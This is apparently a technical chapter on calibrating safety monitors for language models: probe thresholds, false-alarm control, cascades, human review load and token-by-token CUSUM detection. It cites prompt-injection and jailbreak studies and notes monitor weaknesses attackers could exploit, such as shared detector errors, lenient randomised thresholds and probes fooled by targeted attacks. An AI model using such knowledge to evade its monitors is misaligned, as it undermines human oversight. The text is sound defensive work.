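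Applying the rule requires converting probe scores to likelihood ratios. A probe is well calibrated if its scores match the actual fault rates, so that 80% of examples with a score of 0.8 are faulty. If the probe is well calibrated and half of its training examples were faulty, a score of *p* corresponds to a likelihood ratio of Λ = *p* / (1 − *p*). A ratio of 10 then corresponds to a score of 0.91, and a ratio of 20 to 0.95. Real probes are often poorly calibrated, so it is safer to try many thresholds on held-out data and keep the one with the least total harm from false alarms and missed faults.

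### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

Few developers could assign a value to *C*<sub>M</sub> for a deceptive answer or for help with an attack. In the 1930s, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a method that doesn't require one. The designer fixes the largest acceptable false-alarm rate α and looks for the detector that catches the most faults at that rate. Their lemma shows that the best detector again raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a constant. The constant now depends on α instead of the costs, but choosing α still involves a judgement about them.

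In practice, the designer sets the threshold at a quantile of the scores from healthy exchanges. With 10,000 healthy exchanges and α = 1%, 100 of them score above the threshold. This method requires no examples of faults. The designer can even use unlabelled traffic if α is far above the base rate, since 10,000 exchanges would contain only about one fault. This doesn't work at α = 0.01%, because 10,000 exchanges would then allow only one false alarm, about as many as the faults.

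A quantile from a finite sample can be too low by chance. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply a correction called conformal risk control. If *R̂* is the share of *n* safe calibration outputs that a threshold would flag, the threshold must satisfy

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × *R̂* + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 999 safe calibration outputs and a false-alarm limit of α = 1%, the threshold may flag at most 9 of the outputs. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α on average over all possible calibration samples. A stricter version keeps it at or below α for a chosen share of those samples, such as 95%, but needs a threshold that flags fewer outputs. Both guarantees assume that calibration data and later traffic come from the same distribution.

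Schirmer and colleagues tested these thresholds on step-by-step mathematics and on harmful conversations. Calibration kept the false-alarm rates within their limits, but how many faults the monitors caught depended on the signal. On mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, a monitor using a signal from a separate checking model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions at a false-alarm rate near 30%. A monitor using the generating model's own token probabilities caught about half at a similar false-alarm rate.

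The assumption that calibration and test data match can fail even within one benchmark. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an agent, a language model that uses software tools, on tasks where a tool's output contained planted instructions. A probe read the activations just after the agent had read this output and predicted whether the agent would obey. Gao set the threshold to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10% with 95% confidence, but the rate on the test tasks was 18.7%. If the calibration and test tasks had been alike, a rate that high would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring.

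On another dataset Gao found the opposite error. Thresholds meant to allow 5% and 10% false alarms produced only 1% and 2%, and the probe caught just 50% and 65% of the cases it was meant to detect. A threshold that is too cautious stays within its false alarm limit but misses faults that a looser one would catch.

Gao's audit also shows that AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a common summary of detector quality, is a poor guide to alarm performance. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 on the agent's individual attempts, yet at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. In an exploratory test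 on predicting refusals, a different problem, Gao trained a monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for 10% false alarms it caught 81% of cases instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection worse.

The designer also has to choose the unit over which the false-alarm rate is measured. If a detector has ten independent chances to raise an alarm during a task, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it will raise at least one alarm in about 40% of healthy tasks. For a chatbot, the sensible unit is usually the exchange, so the designer should calibrate the threshold on the score that decides whether the whole exchange triggers an alarm, after any smoothing over tokens.

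### Thresholds that follow the operating conditions

In the water tank from the previous section, the residual *y*(*k*+1) − 0.9*y*(*k*) − *u*(*k*) is zero if the tank keeps exactly 90% of its contents at each step. Suppose the true share could be anywhere from 89% to 91%. A tank with no leak can then produce a residual of up to 0.1 at a level of 10 and up to 1 at a level of 100. A fixed threshold of 1 avoids false alarms at a level of 100 but would miss a leak of 0.5 at a level of 10. An adaptive threshold of 0.01 × *y*(*k*), plus a margin for sensor noise, is as low as the model's accuracy allows at every level.

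For a language model, the operating conditions might be the language, the topic, the prompt length or the tools in use. The designer can set a separate threshold for each condition at a quantile of its healthy scores. A single threshold can have an acceptable overall false alarm rate even if its false alarms are concentrated in one group. A text-based monitor in Gao's audit raised false alarms on 2.7% of healthy tasks overall but on 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. That difference is based on only two false alarms, both in Slack tasks, which also shows how little data each group may contain after the data are split.

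Equalising false-alarm rates can conflict with the cost rule. Harmless security questions score higher than ordinary traffic, so equalising the rates requires a higher threshold for security questions. But attacks are also more common among security questions, so under the cost rule they need much less evidence to trigger an alarm, and more false alarms result. If 1 in 100 security questions is an attack and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the required likelihood ratio is 0.1. For ordinary traffic with one attack in 100,000, it is 100. A developer who has promised equal treatment of languages or user groups may still prefer equal rates. Under either approach, the condition that determines which threshold applies must be hard to fake, since an attacker could otherwise disguise a request as belonging to the group with the loosest threshold.

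### What the base rate does to precision

The assistant with 1,000,000 exchanges a day and 100 faults can now have a detector that catches 80% of faults and flags 1% of healthy exchanges. It raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. The precision, the share of alarms that are true, is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Here it is 0.8%.

A detector with low precision can still be worth using. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm and the intervention always works, the 80 true alarms prevent 80,000 units of harm and the 9,999 false alarms cause 9,999 units. If a miss does only 100 times as much harm, the true alarms prevent 8,000 units, so the detector does more harm than good. Refusing 10,000 harmless requests a day may still be unacceptable for other reasons, such as users leaving.

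Published evaluations often hide this problem because their test sets contain so many faults. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of an agent's actions. In test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied this share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. Changing only the proportion of difficult harmless cases made the precision vary from 3.9% to 11.7%.

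Other benchmarks correct for rarity, but with base rates far above the 1 in 10,000 assumed here. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for agents that go beyond their instructions, reports a language-model judge that catches 95.4% of such cases with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. The judge's precision is about 60% at the benchmark's base rate of 8.1%, but would be 0.17% at 1 in 10,000. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), on predicting unethical actions before they happen, counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and reaches a precision of at least 70% at a base rate of 8%. A monitor that catches 75% of cases can meet that standard with a false alarm rate of 2.8%. To reach the same precision at 1 in 10,000, it could raise only about one false alarm in 31,000 healthy cases. A threshold strict enough to achieve such a rate usually misses most real cases, so designers add a second stage.

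### Confirming an alarm with a second detector

In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute checks all traffic and sends suspicious cases to a detector that uses more. Suppose the first stage catches 80 of 100 faults and raises 10,000 false alarms, and the second stage confirms 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. That leaves 72 true and 200 false alarms, a precision of about 26%. The second stage can remove false alarms but can't recover the 20 faults that the first stage missed, so the first threshold should be low.

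The 2% figure applies only to cases that the first stage has already flagged. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary traffic may wrongly flag a much larger share of these, because whatever caused the first detector's false alarm may also cause one in the second. If 30% of the false alarms pass the second stage, precision is about 2%. This can happen even if the detectors aren't nearly identical, for example when some of the first stage's false alarms have a cause that always triggers the second stage and the rest pass at the original 2%.

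| Share of false alarms with a common cause | True alarms left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 200 | 26% |
| 5% | 72 | 690 | 9% |
| 29% | 72 | about 3,000 | 2% |

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause defeats several components that were supposed to back each other up. Ice can block all of an aircraft's airspeed sensors at once, so another sensor of the same type adds less protection than it would if the sensors failed independently. Redundancy protects a system to the extent that its components fail for different reasons.

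Combining detectors can reduce false alarms or catch more faults, depending on the rule used. If each detector catches 80% of faults with a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, requiring two detectors to agree cuts false alarms to 0.01% but lowers detection to 64%. Acting when either one raises an alarm increases detection to 96% but nearly doubles the false alarms. A two-out-of-three vote, which is common for critical sensors, gives 90% detection and 0.03% false alarms. These figures get worse if the detectors share errors.

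Language-model detectors can share errors in many ways. A probe and a text classifier may both respond to alarming words in harmless questions. If one model labelled the training data for both, they may both learn its mistakes, and a test set labelled by the same model would not reveal the problem. The surrounding software can also cause detectors to fail together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*) found during development that infrastructure bugs could let attacks through even if the classifiers were sound. Attackers also deliberately search for failures that detectors share.

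Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much detectors overlap by comparing a probe's scores on attempts to get past a model's safeguards with those of two external classifiers, which are separate language models. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, although all three detectors had learned from the same distribution of examples. Reading activations therefore seems to provide some of the diversity that redundancy requires. However, the result covers only one domain and one company's models, and the lower correlation does not show that the detectors are independent.

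### Probes as a first filter for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, studied what a first stage can do with little compute. They trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to recognise conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They used about 8,000 synthetic examples from GPT-4o for training and tested the probes on six existing datasets, including medical records, mental health posts and harmful requests.

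The best probe designs had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language-model classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used roughly a millionth of the compute. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model classifier 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects users. The 80% detection rate assumed in the running example is therefore optimistic.

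In a post about the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target datasets raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples it exceeded 0.97, better than the best prompted language model. This suggests that part of a new probe's error comes from the mismatch between synthetic and real text, which a developer can reduce with an afternoon of labelling. The post does not give the gain at a 1% false alarm rate, where a cascade would need it.

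High-stakes conversations are far more common than faults, and most call for no correction merely because the stakes are high. If 5% of conversations are high-stakes, the probe's 43% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate give a precision of 69%. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the precision would be 0.4%. The probe is therefore better suited to selecting conversations for closer monitoring than to detecting faults.

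For the second stage, McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the median probe score to a language model and averaged the two scores. This worked better than the probe alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. But half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell between the high-stakes and low-stakes groups. If only one exchange in 10,000 contains a fault, the median is an ordinary healthy score, and the same rule would send the most typical harmless exchanges to the language model. A designer would have to send cases near the alarm threshold instead. The researchers had also removed ambiguous conversations from the test data, which are the ones a second stage would handle most often in real use.

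### Gemini's error weights and two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks. They reasoned that because attacks are rare, a detector should almost never flag ordinary requests, but an occasional false alarm on a harmless security question is tolerable.

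The weights apply to rates, so each combines the severity of an error with a base rate. Minimising 50*f* + 5*m*, where *m* is the share of attacks missed, means raising an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds 50/5 = 10. By coincidence, that is also the ratio derived above for one fault in 10,000 exchanges and a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The weight of 2 for difficult harmless cases did not affect the threshold, because the validation data contained no such cases. The team used it only to score the finished detectors.

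The paper also gives results with a weight of 1 for missed attacks, which raises the required ratio to 50. For the selected probe design, this reduced false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.7% to 0.21%, but increased the share of short attacks missed from 8.58% to 16.71% and of long attacks missed from 3.03% to 9.96%. Kramár and colleagues had started with this weighting but dropped it because the detectors missed too many attacks. Even at the lower threshold, a false alarm rate of 0.7% would mean about 7,000 false alarms a day in a service with a million ordinary exchanges daily.

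Their cascade uses two thresholds on the probe score. The system passes an exchange that scores below the lower threshold and flags one that scores above the upper threshold, without further checks. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash model decides the cases in between. To find good thresholds, the designer can start by assuming that Flash judges every case, then hand cases back to the probe, working inward from both ends of the score range and always taking the next case from the end that adds less error per Flash call saved. Handing cases back sometimes reduces the error, because the probe is right on some cases that Flash gets wrong.

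At its lowest-error setting, the cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash according to the paper's main comparison, but about 3% according to an appendix. A cascade could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

Kramár and colleagues also considered choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, which can make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They point out that an attacker could then repeat a request until it was checked against the more lenient pair. The setting with the lowest error needs no randomness, so they could avoid this risk without losing accuracy.

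### Anthropic's probe-first cascade

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on synthetic conversations generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. An earlier version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this design by splitting a harmful request into parts that looked harmless separately, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the input.

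They first replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the output together with the input. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. A cascade recovered the cost. In the final version, a linear probe on the protected model's activations monitors every exchange, using scores smoothed over tokens. If its score exceeds a threshold, an external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

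*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 × *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 × *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

Here *z* is the input to the sigmoid function. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −4, the result is −0.15, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a positive probe score. Nearly equal weights make theoretical sense because, for well-calibrated detectors with independent errors, the log-likelihood ratios add, and an equal-weight average is half their sum. The designer can adjust the threshold to account for the halving.

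The team paid outside testers to look for attacks. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if a single attack strategy got answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Compute relative to the earlier version | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
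| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150% | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last reduction in compute follows from how much compute each first stage uses and how much traffic it passes on. In the third system, the small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average is about 0.055 units, or about one eighth as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of about 1% extra compute if applied to the traffic of Claude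 Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version the company published.

The evidence for better protection is weaker. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the third system's rate, that many attempts would have produced 1.7 on average, so finding one doesn't show that the final system is more robust. The result does support the claim that the probe reduced computation without an obvious loss of protection. No tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

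The refusal rate comes from a month-long trial of the system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The system escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and marked 0.05% for refusal. For a million exchanges a day, that is 55,000 checks and 500 refusals. Anthropic explains that many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a check, not a refusal, so users don't notice them. If the assumed 100 faults were all among the 500 refusals, precision would be 20%. The actual precision is unknown because neither account gives the number of real attacks in the traffic.

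The company also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious. They cite evidence that targeted attacks can fool linear probes, though these attacks often require access to the model's internals. The combined score does not remove this risk, because the second classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe flags.

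### When the alarms go to people

A loop may also send its alarms to human reviewers, in which case it can raise only as many as they have time to handle. In the process industries, the British publication EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2 treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as manageable. Under both, every alarm should require a response, so an event that nobody needs to act on belongs in a log.

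At one alarm every ten minutes, a reviewer handles 48 in an eight-hour shift. The first-stage detector's 10,079 alarms a day would need 210 reviewers. An independent second stage would reduce these to 272 alarms, which need six reviewers. If the stages share errors and 30% of the false alarms pass the second stage, 3,072 alarms remain and the developer needs 64 reviewers. The ten-minute guidance is for operators who also run a plant, so full-time reviewers might handle more alarms, but a subtle case of deception in a long conversation could take longer than ten minutes to review.

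For *N* exchanges a day and a capacity of *K* reviews, the threshold has to satisfy

*N* × (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*) ≤ *K*

With ten reviewers, *K* is 480. If the first-stage detector sends its alarms directly to them, its false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.04%. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the detection rate then falls from 80% to about 44%. The likelihood ratio at that threshold is about 250, so the threshold would be right if a miss were only 40 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad has a reason to hire more reviewers or improve the second stage.

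Average alarm rates can also understate the load. ISA-18.2 describes more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator as an alarm flood, during which the operator may overlook important ones. A popular news story about a cyberattack could cause a similar flood by prompting many harmless questions that set off a probe. The software can group alarms from the same user or cause and put those with the highest expected harm first. It also needs a rule for alarms that nobody reviews in time, such as holding the reply or sending it to a more cautious model.

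## Deciding token by token

The thresholds so far apply to one score per exchange. A loop that acts while the model is writing decides again at every token, and each decision is another chance of a false alarm. If each healthy token has a false-alarm rate of α and the tokens are independent, a healthy reply of *n* tokens raises at least one alarm with probability

1 − (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup>

A false alarm rate of 0.01% per token gives a 500-token reply a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 0.1% per reply, the designer needs a rate of about 0.0002% per token, or one false alarm in 500,000 healthy tokens.

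A threshold this strict misses almost every faulty token. Suppose that raw probe scores (before the sigmoid function) are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that their mean is 0 on healthy tokens and 1 on faulty ones. Limiting false alarms to one in 500,000 tokens then requires a threshold of 4.6, which only about one faulty token in 6,500 exceeds. The model could write a dozen faulty replies before the alarm goes off. Since faults usually last for several tokens, the designer can do much better by combining scores across tokens.

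### Runs of high scores and moving averages

The simplest way to combine scores is the rule from the court-case example, an alarm after three high scores in a row. If each token exceeds the threshold with probability *q*, independently of the others, the mean wait for *k* high scores in a row is

(*q*<sup>−*k*</sup> − 1) / (1 − *q*)

With the two bell curves above and one false alarm per 10,000 healthy tokens, this gives:

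| Rule | Threshold on each score | Mean wait after the fault starts |
|---|---|---|
| One high score | 3.72 | 305 tokens |
| Three in a row | 1.67 | 84 tokens |
| Ten in a row | 0.20 | 46 tokens |

Requiring a longer run of high scores allows a lower threshold and catches a lasting fault sooner. But a rule that needs ten high scores in a row can't catch a fault that lasts nine tokens, and a single low score resets the count to zero. The rule also counts every score above the threshold equally, so with a threshold of 1.67, a score of 5 counts the same as a score of 1.7.

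A moving average does use the size of each score. The average of 16 independent scores has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single score, so a shift of 1 becomes a shift of four standard deviations. The drawback is that for the first 15 tokens of a fault, the window still contains healthy scores that pull the average down. An exponential moving average works similarly but stores only one number:

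*m*(*t*) = *a* × *x*(*t*) + (1 − *a*) × *m*(*t*−1)

With *a* = 0.1, the exponential average reflects 52% of a shift after 7 tokens and 90% after 22. For both kinds of average, the designer has to choose in advance how much of the past to include. Including more delays the alarm for obvious faults, while including less leaves too much noise to detect subtle ones.

### CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method for industrial inspection that selects the stretch of data automatically. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the distribution of healthy scores and *p*<sub>1</sub> that of faulty ones. For a token with score *x*, the log-likelihood ratio log *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) is positive if the score is more typical of faulty tokens than healthy ones. If the fault began at token *k*, the evidence for it at token *t* is the sum of these log-likelihood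 ratios from *k* to *t*.

Nobody knows *k*, so CUSUM uses the starting point that gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. The detector doesn't have to search through all starting points at each token. The best one is either the same as at the previous token or the current token itself, so the largest sum follows from the previous one:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + log *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*(*t*))/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*(*t*)))

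The detector raises an alarm when *S* reaches a height *h*.

This works because the logarithm has a negative average on healthy tokens and a positive average on faulty ones. The average on faulty tokens is the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D* of *p*<sub>1</sub> from *p*<sub>0</sub>, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same change of sign to detect when a model's reasoning has settled on an answer and can be stopped early.

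For the two bell curves, the logarithm is simply *x* − 0.5, and *D* is 0.5. A fault that starts at the fourth token might produce these values:

| Token | State | Score *x* | *x* − 0.5 | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | healthy | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | healthy | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | faulty | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | faulty | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | faulty | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
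| 7 | faulty | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

The low score at token 5 reduces the detector's total by 0.3, whereas it would have reset a count of consecutive high scores to zero. The floor at zero is equally important because, without it, 200 healthy tokens would bring the total to about −100, and a fault would need about 200 tokens to bring it back to zero.

### Average run length and the limit on delay

Detection delay and average run length describe a detector of this kind. The average run length, γ, is the mean number of healthy tokens between false alarms. For CUSUM with independent scores, γ is at least e<sup>*h*</sup>, so a designer who wants a run length of γ can set *h* = ln γ, which is 9.2 for γ = 10,000. During a fault, *S* rises by 0.5 per token on average, so it takes about 18 tokens to reach 9.2, compared with 84 for the rule that requires three high scores in a row.

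In 1971 Gary Lorden, a statistician at the California Institute of Technology, proved that no detector can do much better. Much of Lorden's early work on detecting changes came out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. Lorden considered the worst case, over every possible starting point of the change and everything the detector might have seen before it. For large γ, any detector with an average run length of at least γ has a worst-case delay of at least about

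ln γ / *D*

and CUSUM reaches this limit. Each faulty token supplies *D* units of evidence on average, and a run length of γ requires ln γ units.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the run length between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Going from one false alarm in 10,000 tokens to one in 500,000 raises *h* from 9.2 to 13.1 and the delay from 18 to 26 tokens. With the single-token threshold, the same change raises the delay from 305 to about 6,500 tokens. Halving the delay at a given run length requires a signal with twice the divergence.

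The formula is only an approximation at practical run lengths. A correction by the statistician David Siegmund puts the true run length for *h* = 9.2 at about 64,000 tokens. A height of about 7.3 would be enough for a run length of 10,000 tokens, with a delay of about 15 tokens. Measuring the run length instead of relying on the guarantee can therefore shorten the delay by a few tokens.

The theory also assumes that the fault continues until the alarm. If the model invents the name of a court case in eight tokens and then returns to real law, *S* rises by only about 4 and usually doesn't reach 9.2. To catch such a fault by its last token, *D* would have to be about 1.15, which requires the bell curves to be 1.5 standard deviations apart instead of 1.

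Lorden's bound applies to one healthy and one faulty distribution with a finite divergence between them, as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out. Healthy text from a language model covers many topics with different score distributions. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves that with a family of healthy distributions, *D* becomes the fault's divergence from the healthy distribution that is hardest to tell apart from it. If harmless questions about computer security have a mean score of 0.6, with the same spread as before, the divergence falls from 0.5 to 0.08, and the minimum delay at γ = 10,000 rises from 18 to 115 tokens. A separate setting for security questions would avoid some of this delay.

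CUSUM also needs to know both distributions, which for a probe must be estimated from limited data. *E-detectors* (2022) shows how to guarantee a minimum average run length without known densities. The designer specifies a family of healthy distributions and constructs a running statistic *M*. On data from any distribution in that family, the expected value of *M* at the alarm must be at most the expected number of tokens until the alarm. If the alarm goes off when *M* reaches γ, the expected number of tokens before a false alarm is therefore at least γ. The guarantee holds only if the family covers the healthy text the model actually processes, and a statistic that allows for more kinds of healthy text usually takes longer to react.

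### Measured delays for hallucinations

Igor Itkin's *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (June 2026) compares real detectors with this limit. It tests them on 2,700 replies from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written replies in which people marked the hallucinated passages. Of the 2,700, 943 contain a hallucination. In the training data, a faithful token is followed by a hallucinated one 0.44% of the time. A hallucinated token is followed by another hallucinated one 90.7% of the time, so hallucinated passages last about 11 tokens on average.

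The detectors use 33 features per token: text statistics, scores for whether one text supports another, and the generating model's log-probabilities. None are activations, so the method works on models whose internals are inaccessible, but the results don't show how fast a probe would be.

Itkin estimates the divergence between faithful and hallucinated tokens at 3.5. At a rate of one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens, the minimum detection delay is therefore ln 100 / 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. A different estimate of the divergence gives a minimum of 1.6 tokens, and the real detectors were much slower than either figure.

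| Detector | Mean delay among caught onsets | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on single tokens | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on single tokens | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a fixed threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A recurrent network keeps a summary of earlier tokens, so it can learn to accumulate evidence, and Itkin treats it as a learned CUSUM. Its detection delay was 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for the linear classifier. But apart from the decision trees, every detector in the table caught under a third of the onsets. If each miss counts as a delay lasting to the end of the reply, the mean delay is 56 to 66 tokens.

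Even these results depend on a very loose limit of one false alarm per 100 tokens. Replies in the data have about 120 tokens, so about 70% of clean replies would contain at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. Correlated alarms cluster in fewer replies, but the limit is still far too loose for a product. It also distorts the share of onsets caught, because an alarm before the onset counts as a miss. This probably explains why the recurrent network with CUSUM caught more onsets, 32%, under the stricter limit of one false alarm per 200 tokens.

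Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from better scores for individual tokens. Of the 19 tokens saved, Itkin attributes about 13 to replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one and 4.5 to accumulating evidence. The remaining two are within the margin of error. CUSUM did badly with the wrong distributions. A version that assumed independent bell curves for all 33 features took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear classifier.

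To explain the gap between 11.5 tokens and 1.3, Itkin calculates how much evidence a score delivers per token. If *m* is half the distance between the average healthy and faulty scores, and σ is the standard deviation of healthy scores, the rate is approximately

*I* = 2*m*² / σ²

and the delay is about ln γ / *I*. For the two bell curves, *m* is 0.5 and σ is 1, so *I* equals *D*. The recurrent network's measured rate was 0.78, less than a quarter of the estimated divergence of 3.5, which predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens. Multiplying all scores by a constant changes *m* and σ equally, so rescaling the network's confidence doesn't help. A more flexible recalibration raised the rate by 12%. Adding features based on whether repeated answers agreed made no difference to the delay.

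One reason may be that hallucinated tokens differ from faithful ones mostly in how widely their features vary. The difference in averages accounts for only 0.40 of the 3.5 units, and a detector that adds up a single score benefits mainly from that kind of difference. Itkin suggests that probes on activations might provide it, but the experiment didn't test any probes.

Evidence may also arrive unevenly. In earlier work that the paper cites, detectors separated hallucinated from faithful text with an AUROC near 0.8 on the first token of a hallucination, but near 0.5, which is chance, on later tokens. If a model's uncertainty is high just before an invented name and low once the name has begun, the tokens after the first add mostly noise to the sum. CUSUM is best when every faulty token carries similar evidence. For a fault that shows only at its start, a strict threshold on single tokens could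 be faster.

### Training a probe to score unfinished text

A developer who trains a streaming probe usually has one label for each whole exchange and doesn't know which tokens are harmful. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences, and only one goes on to give instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training labels the shared opening "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other, so the probe would learn a score near 0.5 for sentences that contain no harm.

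Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they average the raw scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score *z̄*(*t*). Second, they weight the loss at each token according to this score:

*w*(*t*) = e<sup>*z̄*(*t*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> e<sup>*z̄*(*s*)</sup>

loss = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *w*(*t*) × *L*(*y*, σ(*z̄*(*t*)))

Here *y* is the exchange's label, σ is again the sigmoid function, and *L* is the cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a confident wrong prediction. A temperature parameter, set to 1 in the paper, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores.

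In an exchange with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three points, the third point gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.06, because the low scores on the harmless opening hardly count. An unweighted average would give a loss of 2.7 and train the probe to raise those scores. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.0 and the unweighted one 1.0. The weighting therefore allows the probe's scores to stay low until the harm appears, but produces a large loss for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

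That penalty suits a streaming monitor. If an alarm blocks the reply, a false alarm on one token can cut off the rest of a good answer, and a 500-token reply has 500 chances for this to happen. Smoothing makes it less likely. If one raw score jumps to 8 in a passage that otherwise scores −4, the 16-token average rises only to −3.25. In Anthropic's cascade, an alarm from the probe only starts a second check, so a spike that still triggers an alarm does less harm.

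When the probe is in use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which needs less memory. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get around a model's safeguards, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe let through the most attacks when they trained it with neither change and the fewest with both. The best version, which reads all the model's layers, let through about 1.4%. But they counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came at any point in the reply, which they acknowledge may understate how many attacks succeed. The test doesn't measure how much harmful text reaches the user before the alarm.

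Probes trained this way still raise false alarms on harmless questions full of technical terms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (April 2026), He, Sel and colleagues trace this to the weighting, which lets a few high-scoring tokens determine the result. They train their probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows in an exchange. For harmless exchanges, they add a penalty when the scores of suspicious windows vary a lot.

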